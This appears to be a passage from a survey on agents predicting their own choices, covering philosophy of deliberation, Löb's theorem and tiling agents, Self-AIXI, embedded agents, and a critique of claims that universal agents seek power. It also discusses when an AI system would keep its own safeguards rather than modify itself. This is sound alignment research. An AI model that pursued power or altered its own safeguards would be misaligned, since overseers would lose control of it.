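Rabinowicz suggests two uses for the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices. The agent can save time by giving little thought to options it is unlikely to take. The probabilities also help explain why some people can't make up their minds. In a well-known example, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo and believes that Death has predicted his choice and is waiting for him there. The more he inclines towards Aleppo, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, and the better Damascus looks. As he then inclines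 towards Damascus, Aleppo begins to look better again.

Joyce gives an agent's probabilities for its own choices a larger role, as Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. In his model, a belief about what one will decide is unusual because it makes itself true. As an option looks better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on that option, and once the agent is certain, it has decided. Joyce still leaves these probabilities out of the expected utility calculation, because being likely to do something is not a reason to do it.

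Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. An intention that is still forming can be stronger or weaker, just as a belief can. Joyce counts it as partly a belief, whereas Frank Ramsey, who first worked out the betting account of probability in detail, did not. On both views, an agent that is still choosing may disregard evidence about what it is likely to choose. Liu and Price add that we can easily construct an agent with the disputed probabilities by giving someone a digital assistant that uses their past behaviour to estimate what they will do, and counting its estimates among the agent's own.

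Some objections to the strong thesis seem to be about more than words, though. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek points out that someone may think in the morning that they are equally likely to order red or white wine that evening. On the strong thesis, they must drop this probability when they begin to deliberate, although they have learned nothing that counts against it. The thesis also rules out probabilities for some other events. Suppose Hájek is deciding whether to go on holiday to Italy or Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. He then can't give a probability to her worrying, because it would also be his probability of picking Iraq.

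Hájek also finds a gap in Levi's argument. A rational agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without knowing which option is rational, and it may be deliberating to find out. This seems right. Levi's agent already knows that it prefers a to b, so it has little left to deliberate about.

### Whether I will and whether to

An agent that can predict its present choice still has to make it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the kinds of reasons involved. You might believe that you will lose a match because you have evidence that your opponent is better, or decide to lose it because you see some advantage in losing. The evidence bears on whether you will lose, and the advantage on whether to lose. In one of her examples, neuroscientists who can control your thoughts tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You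 believe them, but to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to go.

Hieronymi argues that you can make a choice while still believing a prediction of what you will choose, though many philosophers have concluded that you must first set the prediction aside or look at yourself from a different standpoint. Suppose a friend who knows you well is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend's judgement. You haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you will become more confident in the prediction, so you don't need to set it aside.

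In her view, it is unreasonable to deliberate about an outcome you believe your decisions can't affect, whether or not you are certain what it will be. If you have a 30% chance of developing a fatal disease whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain, but you have nothing to decide. In the adoption case, you are certain of the outcome, but it still depends on you. The case is a good counterexample to the weak thesis if trusting a friend can amount to certainty. Levi could reply that someone who is still deliberating can't have completely ruled out the alternative.

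Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that Hájek makes the relation between deliberating and predicting sound too easy. Suppose you want to run a marathon, and you have kept 30% of your past resolutions to exercise. Now suppose instead that you will certainly train, but can run only if you win a place in a lottery, which you have a 30% chance of doing. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on your running in both cases, but you can decide to keep training and can't decide to win the lottery. If you treat your training as another lottery, you misdescribe your situation and may bring about your own failure. Vavova doesn't conclude that you should ignore your record. Someone who knows how often smokers fail to quit can use that to arrange support or pick a less stressful time.

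### What the dispute implies for later choices

Most people who think deliberation excludes prediction apply this only to the choice an agent is making now. Levi says an agent can predict its own later choices just as it predicts other people's. Joyce similarly says that an agent's freedom to ignore evidence about its current choice doesn't extend to choices it will deliberate about in the future.

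Bets can disturb later choices too, so the betting argument might seem to apply to them as well. For example, if someone offers you a large prize for exercising next Tuesday, you become more likely to exercise. Rabinowicz considers distinguishing later choices from present ones by imagining that you forget the bet as soon as you make it, so that it won't affect what you do on Tuesday. But if you are deciding now whether to exercise, you have no time to forget the bet.

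The strong thesis does have one consequence for a later choice that depends on the present one. Suppose the agent facing two doors thinks it will open the right one with probability 0.8 if it looks through the window and 0.5 if it doesn't. If it also had an overall probability of 0.65 for opening the right door, we could work out how likely it thinks it is to look:

P(look) = (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.5

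An agent that has no probability for looking therefore can't have an overall probability for opening the right door. But it can plan without one by comparing what would follow from looking with what would follow from not looking. Under the strong thesis, it can still use the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, because each is conditional on a present choice. Backward induction uses the same kind of conditional prediction, so an agent can still be a sophisticated chooser even if Spohn and Levi are right.

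Vavova thinks you can also make the lottery mistake by relying on a prediction about your later self, if you are supposed to be deciding what that self will do. Hieronymi agrees that something is wrong when you have to plan around a later choice, because you are treating it as if someone else were going to make it. But she regards this as ordinary weakness of will, which calls for a good strategy. Like White, she rejects a general ban on using self-predictions, and she thinks Professor Procrastinate should decline the review.

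### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own program can go badly wrong by predicting its present choice. In the *five-and-ten problem*, a program must take either $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of the situation. It searches through all proofs up to some very great length for one that establishes two statements of this form:

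if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y

If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. We would expect it to take the $10, since that is worth more.

The trouble comes from the meaning of "if". In the program's logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. Let S be the claim "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0".

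1. Suppose there is a proof of S that is short enough for the program to find. It finds the proof and, because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The program's proof system can carry out this reasoning, because it has access to the program's code.
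5. By a result known as Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and if the search is long enough, the program finds it and takes the $5.

The program has made no logical error. The statement "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, so it doesn't show what would happen if the program did. Like the agent that skips exercise because it expects to skip it, the program makes its prediction true by acting on it. Unlike in the exercise case, taking the $10 would have been better whatever the program predicted.

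One repair, sometimes known as "playing chicken", adds a step before the program compares the amounts. The program looks for a proof that it won't take a particular option, and if it finds one, it takes that option at once. A proof system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof, because the program would make its conclusion false. This also prevents the program from proving S. The rules imply that taking the $10 brings 10, and S implies that it brings 0, so a proof of S would lead to a proof that the program doesn't take the $10. As long as the first search is long enough to cover that second proof, the program can't prove S, and it takes the $10.

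The rule forces the program to satisfy Levi's weak thesis, since the program can never rule out an option before choosing. But the rule's safety depends on the program's assumptions. If a false assumption let a robot prove that it wouldn't drive off a cliff, the rule would make it do so.

An agent that uses probabilities can face a similar problem. The usual formula for the probability of a result given an action divides by the probability of the action, so it is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't take the action. A learning agent can avoid this by occasionally acting at random, but it then has to accept the consequences of its random steps, as the agent on the cliff's edge did.

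### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "P is provable in T". Löb's theorem states:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) only when it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove □P → P for every P, though we might expect a good system to accept that whatever it proves is true. When P is a contradiction, the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

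The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability.

1. We can construct a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "□L → P".
2. If L is provable, then so is "□L → P". If L is provable, T can also prove □L. From these two it can prove P. T can follow this argument, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Combining this with step 2, it proves □L → P.
4. This is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
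5. T can check that proof, so it proves □L. With step 3, it proves P.

Löb's theorem can help agents as well as harm them. Suppose two farmers each run a program that helps with the other's harvest if it can prove that the other's program will help. If there were a proof that both programs will help, both would find it and help. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both farmers get their harvests in. A version of the theorem covers programs that can search only a limited number of proofs.

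### Why an agent can't approve its own kind

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent that relies on proofs could approve a successor like itself, which could then approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. In the simplest design, the agent takes an action only if the theory T proves that the action achieves its goal G. One possible action is building a successor that follows the same rule. The same question arises if the agent leaves itself running, because its later self will act on its own proofs.

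The agent usually can't work out in advance what its successor will do. If it could, it would gain little from having a successor that knows more or thinks better. Let b be any action the successor might take.

1. The agent knows that the successor will take b only if T proves that b achieves G.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that b, if taken, will in fact achieve G.
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, it needs "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G", for every possible b.
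4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for those actions that it can already prove will achieve G.

So the agent would have to check each of its successor's possible actions itself, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent passes a task to its later self mainly to benefit from conclusions it hasn't yet reached, and the obstacle prevents this. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' 2016 model avoids the obstacle only because it already knows what every policy would do.

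### The procrastination paradox

The *procrastination paradox* shows why we can't simply add the missing assumption and let the agent trust whatever its later selves prove. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step, it presses the button unless it can prove that someone will press it later.

On the first day, the agent reasons that tomorrow's self will either press the button or prove that a later self will. The agent trusts that whatever tomorrow's self proves is true, so it concludes that some later self will press the button even if it does nothing today. It therefore doesn't press the button. Every later self can use the same proof to reach the same decision, so none of them ever presses it.

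The agent with a constant horizon also put off its reward forever, but that was because its preferences kept shifting. Here every self wants the same thing and reasons correctly from the assumption that later selves prove only truths. That assumption is false, because each self proves that the button will be pressed, but none ever presses it. The limit Löb's theorem puts on self-trust therefore prevents this mistake.

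### Weaker forms of trust

The most obvious fix is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another that uses T. We could add such an assumption ten times and start with T₁₀, but the tenth successor would use T and have the same problem.

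Benja Fallenstein found a way to keep the same proof system throughout. The system includes a whole number κ, 0 or greater, whose value is left open. It also has a limited rule of trust, which says that if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is above 0, the statement is true of κ − 1. The agent takes an action only if it proves that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. Its later self will prove the same about its own action, so the agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the present one. If the present step is also safe, nothing will go wrong for all κ steps.

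This rule doesn't lead to a contradiction, because it has no effect when κ is 0, and for any larger number it relies only on what holds for the number below. It also makes the agent press the button. The agent now has to prove that someone will press the button within κ steps, and it can't do this by leaving the task to its later self, because κ might be 0, meaning now.

Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed work of this kind in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). The title, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, refers to reasoning about a successor whose choices one can't predict in detail. They argued that ordinary expected utility theory models this poorly, because it has the agent work out the results of every action its successor might take. They thought real agents were unlikely to act only on proofs, but considered proofs the best available model of trusting a reasoner in general terms.

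*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives up proof as the standard of trust. It describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical claim and revises these probabilities each day as it finds more proofs. If the probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy should be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An algorithm that meets this requirement can't keep making a mistake that such a trader could spot, because the trader could profit from it without limit.

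They prove that an algorithm with this property comes to trust its own later probabilities. Let P_n(X) be the probability it gives to a claim X on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly,

P_n( X, given that P_m(X) is above p ) is at least p

Any shortfall shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The exact version gives only partial weight to values close to p, to avoid trouble with sentences such as "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below a half". The property resembles the condition Skyrms used to extend Good's theorem, under which an agent that learns its later self's probability adopts it now. Garrabrant's algorithm approaches that condition even though it can't yet do the calculations its later self will do.

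| Repair | What the agent can trust | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker proof systems | Everything its successor proves | More than a fixed number of successors |
| The number κ | Any number of later selves with the same program | Goals with no time limit |
| Logical induction | Its later probabilities, approximately | Certainty, any fixed date by which the approximation is good, and practical speed |

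Logical induction is the most promising of these for an agent that has to act on uncertain beliefs, but it justifies trust only in the later self's beliefs, not in its choices. Skyrms's compulsive loser could assign accurate probabilities and still pick the worst option. The algorithm also learns little about the consequences of actions it never takes, so an agent built on it could still face a version of the five-and-ten problem.

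### Trusting a later self to maximise expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that choose by expected utility. Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that such agents might trust themselves more easily. Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. They want to know when an AI system would leave its own safeguards in place. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

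Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that knows the coin has landed heads can only lose by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average, so the updateless agent pays. A resolute chooser would also pay, while a sophisticated chooser that expected to refuse would give up to $45 before the toss to bind its later self to paying.

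In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without one and so has the same utility. Everitt and colleagues found something similar for their realistic agent. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem because an agent that settles everything in advance has no later decisions to trust.

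In Dai's earlier version, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately, so it has to predict its other responses. Suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability q to pressing green in the other round, pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red when q is below 1/3. An agent that expects to press red may therefore press red in both rounds and get $5 instead of $10. It would have reason to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

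Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's responses to be at least as good as its own response. They show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but concede that the result rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

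They therefore try to replace it with narrower assumptions. One is that a self-modification can change only one response, and that forcing that response is worth exactly as much as already being disposed to give it. Another is that the agent expects, roughly, that maximising later will do at least as well as any response it could fix now. These assumptions clarify what the agent has to believe about its later self, but the result, like Good's theorem, still assumes much of the trust we wanted to explain.

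## Universal agents that learn a model of themselves

An agent that can't prove what its later self will do could instead learn to predict it by recording its own choices and expecting to choose similarly in future. Researchers have studied this idea in *universal agents*, which are idealised agents with unlimited computing power and almost no initial knowledge of the world.

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers a huge class of possible environments, such as all those that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a positive weight, usually a higher one if the environment is simpler. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next action, and e what it then observes, including a reward r. AIXI predicts e by averaging over the environments ν:

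ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

Bayes' rule shifts the weights w towards environments that have predicted well. AIXI then values each action by backward induction, assuming that it will take the best action at every later step:

Q*(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q*(hae, a′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and hae is the history after a and e. No real computer could carry out this calculation. AIXI doesn't need a self-model, because it discounts geometrically and never makes a mistake, so its later actions will match the ones it assumes.

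### Replacing planning with self-prediction

Game-playing programs such as MuZero search ahead for good moves, and they also train a neural network to predict which moves the search will pick. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), took this idea to its limit. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a second mixture, this time over policies it might be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) × π(a | h)

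Each time the agent acts, Bayes' rule shifts the weights ω towards policies that predicted the action. So ζ is a self-model that the agent learns from its own behaviour. Self-AIXI uses it to value actions:

Q^ζ(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) × [ r + γ × Σ_a′ ζ(a′ | hae) × Q^ζ(hae, a′) ]

Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q^ζ. Its formula differs from AIXI's only in replacing the maximum with an average over predicted actions, which is also how Sarsa differs from Q-learning. Self-AIXI is therefore a sophisticated chooser, but it predicts its own actions from its record instead of by backward induction.

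Choosing one action at a time can match full planning because the improvements accumulate. Each choice is at least as good as what ζ predicted, and ζ then learns from it, so the next choice improves on a better prediction.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI vanishes over time. Let π_S be the policy Self-AIXI follows, and V* and V^π_S the values of AIXI's policy and Self-AIXI's, both calculated with ξ. Then, on histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment,

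average of [ V*(h) − V^π_S(h) ] → 0

The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The true environment is one of those in ξ.
2. The policy π_S is one of those in ζ.
3. Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Let the shortfall at a history be the difference between AIXI's value and the value of acting as ζ predicts. For each action the agent could take, we can work out the expected shortfall afterwards. On average, the largest of these must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent does take, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ.

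The main theorem is stated without the third assumption, but its proof relies on an earlier theorem that includes it. Because ζ gives π_S some weight, ζ gets better at predicting what Self-AIXI does. Once ζ and π_S nearly agree, no single change of action can improve on ζ by more than some small amount β. The third assumption then limits the total shortfall to β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.05, this limit is about 18β, so it goes to zero as β does.

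### A self-model that stays wrong

Suppose Self-AIXI faces a new round of the two-door problem every day, knows exactly how the doors work, and discounts rewards between days but not within a day. If its self-model gives it a 0.5 chance of opening the right door after looking, then it values looking at 4 and guessing at 5, so it guesses. But if it did look, it would then choose the best action and open the right door, so looking is really worth 9. The self-model is wrong only about what the agent would do after looking, and because the agent never looks, it never corrects the error.

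The first assumption doesn't exclude this, because the agent is right about its environment. The second doesn't either, as an example of our own shows. Suppose ζ contains only two policies and initially gives them equal weight:

- The *guesser* always opens the left door without looking. If it had looked, it would open the door with the prize.
- The *fumbler* looks one day in a hundred and otherwise opens a door at random. After looking, it also opens a door at random.

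Self-AIXI infers that if it looked, it would have to be the fumbler, because the guesser never looks. It therefore values looking at 4 and opens the left door, just as the guesser would. After ten days, it assigns more than 99.9% probability to being the guesser, but it still values looking at 4, because looking would prove that it wasn't the guesser. Its self-model now predicts its actions almost perfectly, but it gets 5 a day when it could get 9.

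Only the third assumption can exclude this case, and it comes close to assuming the result. Self-AIXI already takes the best action given its self-model, so if the shortfall settles at some level D, it must come from what would follow some action the agent could take now. Because of discounting, the shortfall after that action must be at least D/γ, which the third assumption rules out. Any lasting shortfall would break the assumption in the same way.

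Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. In our example, the environment is ordinary, and the policies in the self-model cause the problem. A larger class of policies would include many that look and then use what they see, but the agent would look only if these had enough weight among all the policies that look.

An error in the self-model can also help. Suppose we replace the guesser with a policy that looks every day and opens the right door, as long as it has always done so, and otherwise stops looking. Looking would now make Self-AIXI about 99% sure that it is following this policy, so it looks and gets 9 a day. As with the plan to exercise, either prediction is self-fulfilling.

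Catt and colleagues also show, without the third assumption, that if some sequence of policies learns to act optimally in every environment in the class, Self-AIXI does too. But this result assumes that acting as ζ predicts is nearly as good as following those policies, whatever the history. This assumption also excludes our example, and Catt and colleagues haven't yet found an interesting class that satisfies all the assumptions.

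Occasional random actions are a practical solution, because an agent that sometimes looks by accident can find out what it does next. Catt and colleagues included about 200 such actions in each 10,000-step run of a small experiment. They compared computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI, both of which search ahead. To estimate what happens beyond the search, the AIXI approximation assumes it will act at random, while the Self-AIXI approximation uses a learned self-model. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

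| Task | Assumes random later actions | Uses a learned self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Tiger is a standard problem much like ours, in which the agent can give up some reward to listen before opening one of two doors. An agent that expects to open doors at random will undervalue listening, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence is limited because each agent was run only once on each task. The experiment also doesn't test whether choosing one action at a time is enough, since both agents searched more than one action ahead.

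### A class of policies that contains the agent

The second assumption is hard to satisfy. If π_S isn't in ζ, we can't simply add it, because adding a policy changes ζ, which changes the values of actions and may therefore change π_S. We need a class that already contains the policy an agent would compute from it.

Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game who learn by Bayes' rule come to play an approximate equilibrium if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others are using. Small classes of strategies can meet this condition. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each strategy in the class cooperates until some set round, or forever, but defects for good once anyone has defected. A player who expects the other to use one of these strategies does best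 by using one too. Several theorems seemed to show that large classes could not meet the condition.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class of strategies that contains every computable one as well as the best responses to beliefs about the class. They use a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs A more than a half?", where the program may also consult the oracle.

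A program could query the oracle about whether it will output A with probability greater than one half, and then output A only if the answer is no. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the one in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs A half the time, so neither answer is wrong. The proof-based agents in the previous section handle the same kind of self-reference by leaving some statements about themselves unproved.

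Wyeth and colleagues show that the class contains both a self-model ζ that gives positive weight to every policy in the class and a version of Self-AIXI that uses ζ. This version may choose at random when two actions are equally good. The second assumption can therefore hold for a very broad class, a question Catt and colleagues had left open.

The oracle can't be an ordinary program, but at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually approach the right answer without showing how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that separate players could be expected to share an oracle. They find it more reasonable for a single agent to use one oracle for both itself and its environment, which is all that self-prediction requires.

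They also correct the formula for combining policies in the 2023 paper, which doesn't update the policies' weights to account for the action being considered. In the example of the guesser and the fumbler, imagining a look wouldn't rule out the guesser under the uncorrected formula, and the agent would look as soon as it gave the guesser a weight above 0.2. Wyeth and colleagues describe that agent as a kind of causal decision theorist, because it doesn't treat its action as evidence about which policy it is following. The corrected agent does treat its action as evidence, so it concludes that it would fumble. The uncorrected agent could still be trapped if the doubtful policies never look either, because nothing it did would then change their weights.

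Wyeth and colleagues leave the third assumption open, noting that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. A bigger class ensures that the agent can learn to predict the actions it takes, but our trap depends on actions it never takes.

They do prove a result about agents that explore using *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. When several of these agents play an unknown game, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response to the others approaches 1. The agents plan fully within the environment they have picked, so they don't rely on a self-model to value their later choices.

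### When an agent's action is evidence about others

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It uses its actions to update the weights of policies, and its observations to update the weights of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that this separation leaves something out if the world contains similar agents, such as two AI systems built from the same base model.

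Their *embedded* agents use a single mixture ρ over *universes*. A universe λ gives probabilities both for what the agent will do and for what it will observe. When the agent takes action a, the weights change to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Each universe also describes the environment, so an action can change what the agent expects from the environment, even if the action does not affect it.

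They illustrate this with the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An embedded agent that knows it is facing a copy expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

The argument doesn't require an exact copy. Let s be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth 2s, while defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so the agent should cooperate if s is above 0.75. If the agent thinks the other agent is a copy with probability t and otherwise tosses a fair coin to choose, then s = t + (1 − t)/2, and the agent cooperates if t is above 0.5.

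A causal decision theorist rejects this calculation. If the other agent will cooperate with probability c whatever I do, cooperating gives me 2c and defecting gives me 2c + 1, so I should defect. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential approach because it allows new forms of cooperation and resembles how current AI models predict actions and observations together. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they don't settle which approach is rational. The agent in "Pay for Ignorance" also reasoned this way, and it paid to avoid information.

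An embedded agent must also give a positive probability to every action it could take, including the one it is about to choose, because the update above would otherwise divide by zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this "a grain of uncertainty". This requirement fits Levi's weak thesis about deliberation but conflicts with the strong one, on which an agent gives its present options no probabilities.

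They point out that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement. But if the agent considers an action that it would otherwise never take, its prediction may come mostly from that universe. In the two-door example, the agent would predict that after looking, it would open a door at random, as the fumbler does.

This affects only embedded agents that rely on their self-model. Meulemans and colleagues describe one design that, like AIXI, plans fully and ignores what ρ predicts about its own later actions. Another, like Self-AIXI, plans only one step ahead and uses ρ for everything after that. They show that the second comes to act like the first only under additional assumptions.

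Their convergence theorem resembles the first step of the proof for Self-AIXI. If the true universe, including the agent itself, has some weight in ρ, the agent's predictions become accurate for the history it is producing. They also use reflective oracles, and a new alternative to these oracles, to construct broad classes of universes for which this condition holds.

They prove that several embedded agents playing a repeated game approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions that no agent takes. For example, an agent might cooperate forever because it believes the other would defect if it defected, and never find out whether that is true. The agents converge to an equilibrium based on their real similarities only under further conditions.

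Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to expect others to resemble it, because a universe in which two agents share a program has a shorter description. They prove that under a standard simplicity prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This makes their approach less arbitrary, but the theorem guarantees only that the amount of information is above zero, so it may be very small. In the dilemma above, an agent that initially considers both choices equally likely for each player needs about 0.19 bits of this information before it will cooperate.

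### Does Self-AIXI seek power?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim that universal agents seek power for its own sake, as well as for the rewards it brings. If they are right, the instrumental reasons that Turner and colleagues studied don't fully explain power-seeking.

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the state it ends up in. An agent in a hall with eight exits, each leading somewhere different, has an empowerment of 3 bits. If all its actions lead to the same state, its empowerment is 0. *Variational empowerment* is an easier-to-calculate approximation.

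Hayashi and Takahashi start from a modified Self-AIXI, which chooses the action with the highest value of

Q^ζ(h, a) − λ × ln[ π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) ]

where π* is the optimal policy and λ is now a number that sets the strength of the new term. They then break variational empowerment into two parts:

variational empowerment = − (divergence of ζ from π*) + mutual information

The divergence is 0 if the self-model ζ predicts exactly what the optimal policy π* would do, and positive otherwise. They argue that as Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π*, so the divergence goes to 0 and the agent maximises its variational empowerment. They conclude that the agent seeks states that give it more control.

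In their abstract, Hayashi and Takahashi describe the new term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but Catt and colleagues' definition doesn't include it. In the body of the paper, Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that their rule generalises the original, which they recover by setting λ to 0. The term also requires the agent to know the optimal policy, and Self-AIXI was designed to work without that knowledge.

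The sign of the term is also a problem. Suppose π* looks with probability 0.9 and ζ gives looking a probability of 0.5. If λ is 1, looking loses about 0.6 and not looking gains about 1.6, so the term pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. The paper introduces λ as positive but later treats it as negative, which would push the agent toward the optimal policy.

The divergence also doesn't have to disappear. Self-AIXI's value provably approaches AIXI's if the three assumptions hold, but two policies can have the same value and still lead to different choices, for example when two actions are equally good. Hayashi and Takahashi also state the theorem without the third assumption, so they don't consider a self-model like the one that keeps the agent guessing between the doors.

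Even if we grant all this, the conclusion about power doesn't follow. The maximisation in their equation adjusts only ζ, which appears only in the divergence. When the divergence falls to 0, variational empowerment equals the mutual information, however small that is. Learning to predict itself therefore gives the agent no reason to go where it has more control.

Suppose an agent can enter a closet, where it gets a total reward of 10 and its actions have no effect, or a hall with eight exits, where it gets a total reward of 5. The original Self-AIXI enters the closet if it predicts these rewards correctly. As the agent's self-model learns this choice, the divergence falls to 0. But the agent's empowerment is 0 in the closet, compared with 3 bits in the hall.

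Hayashi and Takahashi support their conclusion with a similar comparison, in which two regions offer the same short-term reward but one offers more control. They say an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent between the two, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control. That is true, but AIXI also considers long-term reward, so it would already prefer that region if the extra control led to more reward later. If the total rewards were equal, it would have no preference.

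They also argue that AIXI is inherently curious, because its planning is equivalent to minimising the free energy of active inference. One step of this argument turns AIXI's values into probabilities, so that the action with the highest value becomes the most probable. We could do the same with any quantity that an agent maximises, so this step isn't evidence that AIXI is curious. AIXI seeks information only when it expects the information to improve its later rewards.

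Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as "primarily conceptual", and they argue for power-seeking in words without proving it. Their suggestion does apply to an agent whose designers reward it for empowerment. The agent facing the closet and the hall would choose the hall if it got a bonus of more than 5/3 per bit of empowerment. It would then seek control for its own sake, but because of the bonus, not because it predicts its own choices.

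## What built systems predict about themselves and do with it

Researchers have looked for self-prediction in systems that, unlike Self-AIXI, can be run, including a game-playing network, commercial language models and agents that follow hand-written plans. For each system, we can ask whether it represents its later actions, whether it predicts them accurately, and whether those predictions change what it does now. The last is the hardest to establish, because a system might predict its own behaviour and also prepare well without the prediction causing the preparation. To show that the prediction matters, an experimenter has to change it, keep the rest of the problem the same, and see whether the preparation changes.

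### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to play the game on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no procedure for searching ahead. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this kind play better with extra time to compute, as a planner would, but elaborate rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

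Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for two facts about each square of the board:

- whether the player will step onto the square later, and from which direction it will next do so
- whether the player will push a box off the square later, and in which direction it will next do so

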